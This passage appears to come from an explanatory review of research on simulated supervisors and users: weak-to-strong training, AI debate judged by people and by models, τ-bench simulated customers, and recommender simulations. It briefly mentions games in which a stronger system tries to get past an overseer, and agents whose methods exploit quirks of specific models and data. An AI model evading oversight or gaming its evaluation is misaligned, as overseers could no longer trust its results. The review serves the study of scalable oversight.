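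The highest recovery figure comes from experiments in which AI agents did the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days.

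The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

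The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct labels. Burns's team had also checked its methods against correct labels many times, but kept its largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Nobody supervising a system beyond human ability would have such a score. The 97% therefore shows that good methods exist for this pair of models, but not that anyone could have found them without the correct labels.

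Another design uses real human labels, so no model has to imitate human mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) assumes that people can label easy examples correctly, trains a model on those, and tests it on hard ones. Training on easy examples closed 70% to 100% of the gap between a model without supervision and one trained on hard examples. But the test works only on questions that people have already answered reliably, and the models may have seen some of those answers before. The benefit may also shrink when the hard examples are much harder than the easy ones.

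### Debates judged by people and by models

Another approach is to help the supervisor. In *debate*, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

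*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used only human judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and tested both people and language models as judges.

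| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Khan's study, both human and model judges did best with debate and second best with consultancy, where they had a single unreliable adviser. Debate beat no help by 28 points for both kinds of judge. It beat consultancy by 22 points for models but only 10 for people, because consultancy helped people a lot and models little. A team that tested only models would have correctly chosen debate, but would have expected more than twice the advantage over consultancy that people got.

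The debaters' skill also mattered. Michael's team found no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued, because it was bad at misleading judges and often repeated quotations it had already used. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan's team had each debater write 16 versions of an argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive, which probably explains why debate did better in their study.

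With these stories, the judge's handicap is not having read the text. A person supervising a much more capable system might have all the information and still not follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and questions with images, where judge and debaters saw the same material and differed only in ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged. The researchers list the lack of human judges as a limitation.

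Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, as it had with people. Compared with simply answering the question, debate helped most judges when they hadn't seen the text. When the gap was one of ability, the results were mixed:

- The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

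Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepared their judges better for answering questions directly than for weighing arguments. If so, the weakness is in the simulated judges, and people might benefit more from the same debates. They also noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments as less persuasive than its ability would suggest, and they speculate that the judges preferred models from their own family. Such a preference would distort the persuasiveness ratings, which depend only on judges' choices. It would affect the accuracy figures less, because accuracy is scored against an answer key and the same model argued both sides in the main experiments.

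Consultancy is also easy to beat when the adviser is wrong half of the time, because a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In practice, the adviser would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right. In Kenton's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the questions where the gap was one of ability, so a judge who always believed it would score 84%. When the adviser could choose its answer, debate gave no overall advantage, though it made judges much better at catching the adviser's wrong choices. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar result from two studies with people, in which human judges were no more accurate with simple kinds of assistance than after consulting a modern model that chose its own answer.

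### A direct comparison in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models as judges using the same procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners or "mirror life". Judges answered once before reading the debate and once after.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
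| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People scored 49% after consultancy, compared with 51% before. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77%, about the same as its accuracy after debate. In this study, debate worked better than consultancy for people, but not for the only model tested with both.

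The evidence for people is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. They started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some improvement was likely anyway. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people, and with that few, their final score of 58% isn't clearly better than guessing. But a second group, who read debates before discussing them with others, improved from 52% to 63%. That change wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

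Most of the models were also poor stand-ins for someone who doesn't know the subject. They answered at least 84% of the questions correctly without help, so debate could correct few of their answers but could mislead them on many. A model can be weaker than the debaters and still know far more about the topic than the person it represents.

Carro's team tried to fix this by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell to 52%, close to the human starting point. But that average combined 91% for copies with the true belief and 13% for copies with the false one, and debate moved them to 93% and 8%. Unlike a person with a false belief, a model instructed to hold one may treat changing its mind as disobedience, so the test can't separate stubbornness from compliance. Results also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's copies with false beliefs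 improved from 4% to 20%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study with assigned beliefs, found a difference in the other direction. Language models played people with particular backgrounds and views on COVID-19. After reading debates about factual claims, the models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. The models may be better judges for that reason, but the gap also means they simulated the people they were playing less accurately.

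The accuracy of people's majority vote rose from 43% before debate to 63% after it, but panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did not improve significantly. Seven copies also did no better than three, which fits the earlier finding that related judges make the same mistakes. When panels of seven mixed models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

### The case for simulating weak supervisors

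People can't yet practise supervising systems that surpass them at everything, and waiting until they have to would leave no time to compare methods. Burns and colleagues point out that their experiment works with any pair of models and any task with correct labels. Using models also saves human time, so experiments can be much larger. Carro's team collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models, and Kenton's experiments took about five million model calls.

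Researchers can also vary the gap in ability between supervisor and system, which is hard to do with people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the gap in debate and three other games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger. The 2026 paper moves closer to practical use by having weak judges use debate to assign training rewards.

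A failure here can be informative, as it can in a same-model test, because both differences Burns's team describes probably make weak-to-strong training look easier than it would be with people. If simple training recovers only a tenth of the gap on human preferences under these conditions, it is unlikely to do well under harder ones. The same reasoning doesn't apply to debate, where people have sometimes benefited more than the models standing in for them.

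Burns's team suggested checking its approach directly by having third graders, aged about eight or nine, label the training data for a strong model. The children would make human mistakes, and adults could still supply the correct answers. Researchers could then compare how much the strong model copies the children's mistakes with how much it copies those of an equally accurate small model.

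## Simulated customers compared with real people in agent tests

The simulated overseers described so far give labels, grades or advice. A *simulated user* takes part in the task, playing the customer, shopper or student whom the system serves. Developers rely on simulated users to test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that handles returns or flight bookings has to get information from someone during the task, so a fixed list of questions can't test it.

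Yao and others introduced τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, in 2024. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop and follows a written instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a backlight. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database, and changes orders within the company's policies. At the end, a program passes the agent only if the database is exactly as it should be and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

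In early 2026, two teams kept the tools and this rule but put people in the customer's place.

### 451 people playing customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, producing 495 conversations with an agent running GPT-5.2. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

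The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. This may be because the simulated customers were more polite and wrote fewer very short messages. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns had fewer than three words, compared with 29.0% for people.

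Simulated customers also volunteered more information than real people did. In one task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, asked to return an air purifier, gave a name and postcode in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. The person with the same instruction typed a name and a postcode, let the agent ask for the rest, and took eight turns. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details would have had little trouble with GPT-4o.

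Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into a *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare behavior: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these four averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

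For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. For very short turns it scores 7.

The fifth score depends on the *calibration error*, which measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into levels of difficulty, calculate the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and average over the levels. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones with simulated customers, but on 40% and 60% with people. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, both overall rates are 50%, but the calibration error is 0.20. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

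| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 87 | 98 | 88 | 94 | 97 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 87 | 75 | 88 | 74 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 89 | 68 | 77 | 74 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 77 | 73 | 88 | 72 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 84 | 75 | 72 | 74 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
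| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39 | 77 | 60 | 59 | 74 | 0.129 | 66.0 |
| UserLM-8B | 31 | 51 | 57 | 80 | 67 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

Even between groups of people, the calibration error is 0.081, since chance differences in either direction add to it. GPT-4o's 0.096 is quite good by comparison, although its style is among the least human in the table. A simulator can write very differently from a customer and still lead the agent to succeed about as often on tasks of similar difficulty.

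The gap between people and simulators may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each participant had played the role properly and kept only the conversations it approved. One researcher also judged 51 of the conversations and found 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 rejected 6 of those 40. If GPT-5 tended to reject terse or uncooperative customers, the remaining people would resemble language models more than the full group did. AlpacaFarm took a similar risk by removing a crowdworker who disagreed with GPT-4.

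### Ratings, rewards and satisfied customers

Simulated customers can also rate the agent after the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the human participants did, by 55% of the rating scale for how human-like it was and by 18% of the scale for its overall score. However, it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

People's verdicts bore little relation to τ-bench's scoring rule. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the rule, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of these conflicts come from the rule, which accepts only one final database state and doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. When people reported that company policy had blocked their request and the agent had explained this clearly, the agent passed 81% of the time.

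But people aren't always the better judges, since a customer can leave satisfied without realizing that the agent ordered the wrong item. Later audits also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. The 63.6% success rate therefore measures how often people led the agent to the expected result, which is different from how often it served them well.

### Participants in four countries

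Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran all 115 retail tasks with each of four language models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulated customer moved the agent's score by nearly nine points, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

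For the human test, the team chose 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty. To measure difficulty, they had run every task five times with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design. With American participants, the success rate was 45.2%.

The table shows the agent's success by group, with the calibration error in percentage points.

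| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
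| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers. Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time, and this difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

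A single simulated success rate doesn't show this variation. However, the study can't show that dialect itself caused the variation, because all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black. The two groups wrote similarly on the simple measures the team reported, such as words per turn and politeness.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Developers who rely on simulated tests may therefore work on the wrong problems. But some of the human mistakes probably came from the role-play, because participants had to remember details from a paragraph of instructions,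 such as wanting a larger water bottle, that a real customer would already know.

### Difficulty levels based on five runs

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy. American participants succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks that never succeeded in simulation, and on 39.0% of those that succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

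Regression to the mean could produce the first result by itself. Suppose the agent completes a task 30% of the time, whether the customer is simulated or real. There is a 17% chance that it fails all five simulated runs and the researchers file the task under 0%. When the agent then succeeds 30% of the time with real people, the simulation wrongly seems too pessimistic. The opposite happens with tasks the agent completes in all five runs, which may explain why the simulation overestimated success on easy tasks in every country.

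The result for moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain by regression to the mean. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent succeeded on about 68% of all retail tasks and 60% of this group, so regression should have raised the group's rate slightly. With people as customers, the rate was far lower. But the group had only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the drop. Rerunning the simulation on the 18 tasks and comparing the new results with people's would have removed the effect of regression. Regression can't explain the gap between dialects, because all participants drew their tasks from the same 18.

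The same noise affects an experiment in which the team told the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks (61%) moved to a different difficulty level, which the team interprets as sensitivity to the prompt. But even with an identical prompt, a task that succeeds half the time would change level in about 75% of repeats, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so in 54%. The observed 61% falls between these rates, so chance could have caused all of the changes.

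Zhou and colleagues used a steadier measure of difficulty, the agent's average success across all their simulators, so this problem should affect their calibration errors less.

### How much of the gap is circularity

τ-bench limits circularity by grading the agent on whether the final database matches the expected one. A simulated customer's approval therefore can't earn the agent credit for a wrong order, and if both misread an instruction in the same way, the agent fails. The conversation could still introduce shared error, for instance if the simulator phrases its requests in ways that are especially easy for a related agent to follow.

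The evidence doesn't show that agents do better with simulated customers from their own model family, which we would expect if the resemblance mattered much. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, a GPT-4o agent talking to a GPT-4o customer had the second-lowest success rate of the four combinations, eight points below the one with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The results from Zhou and colleagues fit this too. Their agent was an OpenAI model, and 7 of their 27 general-purpose simulators came from OpenAI. The agent did better with most of the 27 than with people, so at least seven simulators from other companies must also have made its job easier. In their main results, calibration error averages 0.119 for the five OpenAI simulators and 0.122 for the seven general-purpose ones from other companies.

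The researchers also repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five simulators. The ranking on the index stayed much the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash came fourth, behind two OpenAI models. This repeat provides little evidence about circularity because no people talked to the Gemini agent, so the team had to compare the simulated customers with people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

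Language models in general seem to rate the agent's manner more highly than people do. Circularity is more likely in GPT-5.1's generous ratings, because it was rating an agent from its own family, but simulators from other companies had about the same average error relative to people's ratings (25% of the scale, compared with 26% for OpenAI's simulators).

Most of the gap therefore looks like plain inaccuracy, in that the simulated customers are too clear and too helpful. However, these comparisons can't exclude an error common to all language models. Developers train nearly all of them to be helpful assistants, so any company's simulators may write the kind of text that any company's agents handle best.

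Even simple inaccuracy in simulated customers can change how agents rank if helpful customers hide a weakness that only some agents have, such as failing to ask for missing details. Both human studies tested a single agent, so they could not have detected this. Repeating them with several agents, including some that differ widely in how they ask questions, would show whether it happens.

### Better prompts, trained users and real profiles

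A stronger model is not reliably a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues compared each simulator's index with its general ability as measured by a public leaderboard. Within the GPT series, more capable models tended to be better simulators, but this didn't hold in other families. With the Gemini agent, Gemini 3 Flash scored 12.5 points lower than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Telling the simulator how people behave can also make it a worse match for them. The same team wrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. When Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulated customers typical names and home cities from each country, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants and rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. Noise in the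 difficulty levels may account for part of both changes.

Naous and others took another approach and trained a model, UserLM, specifically to act as a user. How realistic it appears depends heavily on the measure. In *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), a classifier trained to recognize human-like behavior gave UserLM 0.56 and three other methods between 0.09 and 0.48. In the τ-bench study, UserLM scored only 62.0 on the index, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with UserLM than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM's difficulty in following complicated instructions, so a lower success rate does not prove that a simulated customer is more realistic.

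A more recent trained simulator did better on outcomes. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.069 on τ-bench for its 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.135 for the rival simulator Osim-8B and 0.188 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.5.

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept general-purpose models but gave them profiles of real people. They took conversations between people and GPT-4o from a public collection and had GPT-4o turn each person's habits into up to 15 commands, such as leaving out final punctuation, with examples from that person's messages. This produced 7,275 profiles. To test a profile, they had a simulated user with that profile hold a new conversation on the same subject as the real person's, and a judge decided whether the two users matched in five respects.

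The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge, one of the five traits compared, matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average match rate on the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, so the profiles helped a lot, but most simulated users still didn't match on those traits. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played the user, acted as the agent and judged the result, so it may have detected traits that it had written into the profiles.

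Kantharuban and Mueller applied the same kind of matching test to human conversations from the τ-bench study, using newer models. RealUserSim's profiles raised the match rate from 0.28 to 0.42 with GPT-5.4 mini, but lowered it from 0.19 to 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.23 to 0.14 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. This test was harder than the original because they had removed the example messages from the profiles, but the results still suggest that part of the first result depended on GPT-4o.

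On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a more realistic test, but they didn't test the agent with real people on these tasks. Some of the new failures seem to come from poor simulation. In one task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A simulator with a hesitant person's profile immediately agreed to cancel. The researchers had told the simulator to give the profile the highest priority, so the style could easily override the task.

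Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, represents a person's conversation as a list of numbers, then turns the list into written instructions for any language model. They found that CUE reproduced human success rates and failures better than other persona-based methods, and that ranking simulators by how human they seem gives a different order from ranking them by outcomes.

Measures of human likeness can be circular too. A method called PPol scored 0.89 on the behavior classifier with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, while CUE scored 0.57. Kantharuban and Mueller point out that PPol's developers had tuned it using the same list of behaviors that the classifier uses. When a language model was used to distinguish simulated conversations from human ones, CUE did slightly better than PPol with Gemini, but PPol still did better with GPT-5.4 mini.

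In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures detect serious faults. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping early. Three existing sets of measures caught only five or six of them. All three missed a simulated user that excused one agent's mistakes and gave it warmer feedback, although this changed how the agents ranked. This kind of fault would make a test circular. The team's own set of measures caught all ten faults, but the team had also designed the faults.

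### Simulated people who change between conditions

A simulated user can also distort a comparison if its persona changes with the agent. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health coaches who each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the language model plays a serious athlete. The other speaks in general terms, and the model plays someone less active. Any difference in the ratings might then come from the change in persona rather than from the coaching.

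Suppose athletes rate both coaches 4 out of 5 and less active people rate both 3. If the simulated customer acts like an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and 20% with the other coach, their average ratings are 3.8 and 3.2. The technical coach appears better by 0.6 points, though neither group prefers it. In an experiment with people, random assignment prevents this, because talking to a coach doesn't change whether a participant is an athlete.

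In the paper's terms, let a be the condition and x the kind of person. The simulated average is

sum over x of P(x | a) × (average rating by people of kind x under a)

In a randomized experiment, the mix of people, P(x), is the same under every condition a. A language model simulating customers infers their unstated details from the whole conversation so far, so the mix becomes P(x | a) and can change with the condition.

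To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things the experiment couldn't have changed, such as race, citizenship and political party. They measured the distance between two conditions by adding up the differences in the share of users giving each answer, then halving the total. If 60% say they are Democrats and 40% Republicans in one condition, and the reverse in the other, the distance is 0.2.

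The team tested six models in three settings. In one, simulated people read a leading statement before answering an opinion survey. In the other two, an agent discussed a book or a film favorably or unfavorably, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models showed substantial drift. Chance creates some apparent drift even when nothing has changed, because each simulated person had so few repeats. But the estimated effects of the conditions also shifted as the researchers reduced the drift.

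In the film test, the two oldest and smallest models drifted least. Lin and colleagues suggest that these models are worse at inferring unstated details from context. This is another reason a more capable model may not be a better simulated user.

As a partial remedy, the researchers asked the simulated users for more details about themselves, added one set of answers to each description, and ran both conditions again with the same description. Adding answers to questions closely related to the experiment reduced drift for many of the models. Adding only region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models in the survey, so a longer description doesn't necessarily reduce it. GPT-OSS-20B changed little in the conversations with agents.

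τ-bench probably leaves less room for drift, because its instructions state what the customer wants and which orders they have placed. They often don't fix how patient the customer is or how readily they accept a substitute. Two agents with different manners could therefore face customers who differ in exactly these respects, even though both start from the same instruction.

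## Simulated users in recommender research

A simulated τ-bench customer receives written instructions about what to buy or return, but someone choosing a film often doesn't know what they want until they see it. Researchers testing a *recommender*, a program that picks films, products or other items for each person, therefore have to give the simulated user tastes as well as a task. Recommenders also model people's tastes, so the model behind the simulated user can easily resemble the one being tested.

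A company's logs can't replace simulated users, because they record only how people reacted to what the company recommended. If a service showed someone ten films, its log can't show how that person would have reacted to the thousands of others, some of which a new recommender might pick. The old recommender also influenced which films people rated, so even a huge log gives a skewed picture of their tastes.

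*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) compares simulated users with user studies and live A/B tests. Each new round of a user study needs new participants, because the previous ones have learned from the experience. Live A/B tests, which give different versions of a service to different users, measure real behavior, but a bad version may annoy the people who get it. Simulated users avoid both problems. Balog and Zhai also point out that the standard test on stored data is already a simple simulation, with assumptions about the user that researchers rarely state.

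Interest in simulated users is growing quickly. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language-model agents in recommender systems and found roughly 30 papers from 2024 and 90 from 2025. The share of these papers that used agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% to 24.7%. They list the calibration of these users as an unresolved problem.

### Tastes as dot products

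Matrix factorization, a standard method for recommenders, describes each user and each item by a short list of hidden numbers, called a vector. One number might correspond to how much action a film has and how much the user likes action, although nobody labels them. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

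predicted rating = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors to make the squared errors on known ratings as small as possible, usually with a penalty for large values.

Many simulators produce their "true" ratings in the same way. A small example shows what this does to a test. Suppose each user and each film has a single hidden number. The three users have 1, 2 and 3, and the three films have 1, 2 and 1. Ignoring the usual five-star limit, multiplication gives these ratings:

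| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| User 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| User 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the table has rank one. A learner that assumes this needs only the first row and the first column to work out the other four ratings. User 3 rated film 1 three times as high as user 1 did, so the learner multiplies user 1's rating of film 2 by three and correctly predicts that user 3 will rate film 2 a 6. In a rank-one table with 1,000 users and 1,700 films, one complete row and one complete column, or 2,699 ratings, would determine all 1.7 million.

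Suppose a real person in user 3's place watches film 2 and rates it 2. The prediction is off by 4, and the simulation could never have revealed this error. That person's row would be 3, 2, 3, which is not a multiple of 1, 2, 1, so no choice of hidden numbers can produce it alongside the other ratings. Adding random noise to the simulator would only scatter its ratings around 6.

The simulation can also make the worse method look better. Suppose a simpler learner predicts each film's average known rating. The only known rating of film 2 is user 1's, which is 2, so the learner predicts 2. In the simulation this prediction is off by 4 and the rank-one learner's is exactly right. With the real person, the simpler learner is exactly right and the rank-one learner is off by 4.

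### Offline scores tested on simulated audiences

Toolkits such as RecSim (Ie and others, 2019) let researchers build a simulated audience and decide how its tastes change over time. Krauth, Dean and colleagues built a similar toolkit for *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) to test whether scores on stored ratings predict how well a recommender does once users respond to it. In six simulated environments, they tested eleven recommenders, including one that used random guesses and one that had access to the true ratings.

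In most environments, the researchers drew 100,000 ratings and tuned each recommender on them. The recommender then made suggestions to a group of users, collected their ratings and retrained, until it had 200,000 ratings in total. The researchers used two offline scores. One measures the typical error in predicted ratings, and the other, nDCG, measures whether the items a user likes best appear near the top of the list. Both scores predicted the average rating of the recommended items in all six environments, although improving an already good score made little difference.

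The "online" users were simulated, and the same users had supplied the offline ratings. Krauth and colleagues drew those ratings evenly from all users and items, which removed the skew found in real logs. This let them isolate other effects, but that skew is an important reason why offline scores can be misleading. They cite three studies of deployed recommenders that found inconsistencies between offline and online results, and another in which a richer set of offline scores predicted online performance.

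One environment was based on real data. The team used a program called LibFM to fit a factorization model to the MovieLens 100K film ratings, then treated the model's latent factors as the simulated users' true tastes. Two of the eleven recommenders were also LibFM factorization models. The simulation therefore left out any feature of real tastes that LibFM couldn't represent, which suited those two recommenders.

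The other environments are less independent than they look. In one, each item belongs to a topic and each user likes every topic to a different degree. A user's preference for an item is also a dot product here, since the item's vector can have a 1 for its own topic and a 0 for every other. A factorization model can therefore represent these preferences exactly, apart from the noise.

Changing the assumptions about users also changed how well the methods did. With fixed tastes, recommending the highest-rated items to everyone was about as good as recommending at random. When repeated exposure made users like a topic more, this method did much better, because it pushed everyone toward the same few topics. A neural recommender called CF-NADE did much better when tastes were fixed. Researchers can turn such effects on and off in a simulation, which would be impossible with real people, but they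 can't learn from it which setting resembles a real audience.

### Users built as extreme cases

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) built deliberately extreme users rather than trying to build realistic ones, which they consider at least as hard as building a good recommender. One user always takes the top suggestion, another picks at random, and others strongly prefer or avoid popular items.

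These simulated users were tested on a large recommender already in service. Each started with one random item, on average near the 50th percentile of popularity. Users who chose at random from the recommendations first picked an item that was, on average, 33.5 percentile points more popular than their starting item. After 50 steps, their choices were still around the 83rd percentile. Because these users had no preferences, the shift toward popular items must have come from the recommender.

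In the long term, popularity fell slightly on average after the initial jump, but it rose for 41% of the random users. Users with a strong preference for or against popular items gradually received items that suited them less well, so their choices ended up spanning a narrower range of popularity than at the first step.

This design carries little risk of circularity, because a user who picks at random shares no model of taste with the recommender, and the user's approval doesn't count as success. The results show what the recommender does to someone who behaves this way, which is useful for finding harmful behavior. They don't show how many real people behave this way.

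### SimUSER and live experiments

Language models can make simulated users more realistic. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 1,000 people whose real ratings were available. For each person, the model proposed five personas, each with an age, a personality and an occupation. The program kept the persona with which the model rated the person's own items highest relative to other people's items. It also filled the agent's memory with the person's past ratings and a graph of who had liked what. The agent then browsed pages of recommendations, chose what to watch, rated it and decided when to leave.

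In one test, SimUSER agents were shown 20 films, 10 of which their real counterparts had rated, and had to recognize which ones. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 69% and 58% for two earlier kinds of agent, so they captured something about individual tastes. Some of their accuracy may come from information about films in GPT-4o-mini's training data. When Bougie and Watanabe used only films whose genre the model couldn't identify, rating errors rose for every type of agent, though least for SimUSER.

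The agents also ranked recommenders in a plausible order. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 2.66 with random recommendations, 3.32 with the most popular films, 3.65 with matrix factorization and 3.92 with LightGCN, a method that learns from the graph linking users to items. But the agents and these recommenders had learned about the users from the same dataset. The researchers kept test ratings out of the agents' graph memory, which stops an agent from looking up the answer there but doesn't fill gaps in the data. If someone loves westerns but has never rated one, neither the agent nor the recommender will learn this from the data, and the agent won't give a lower rating to a recommender that never suggests a western.

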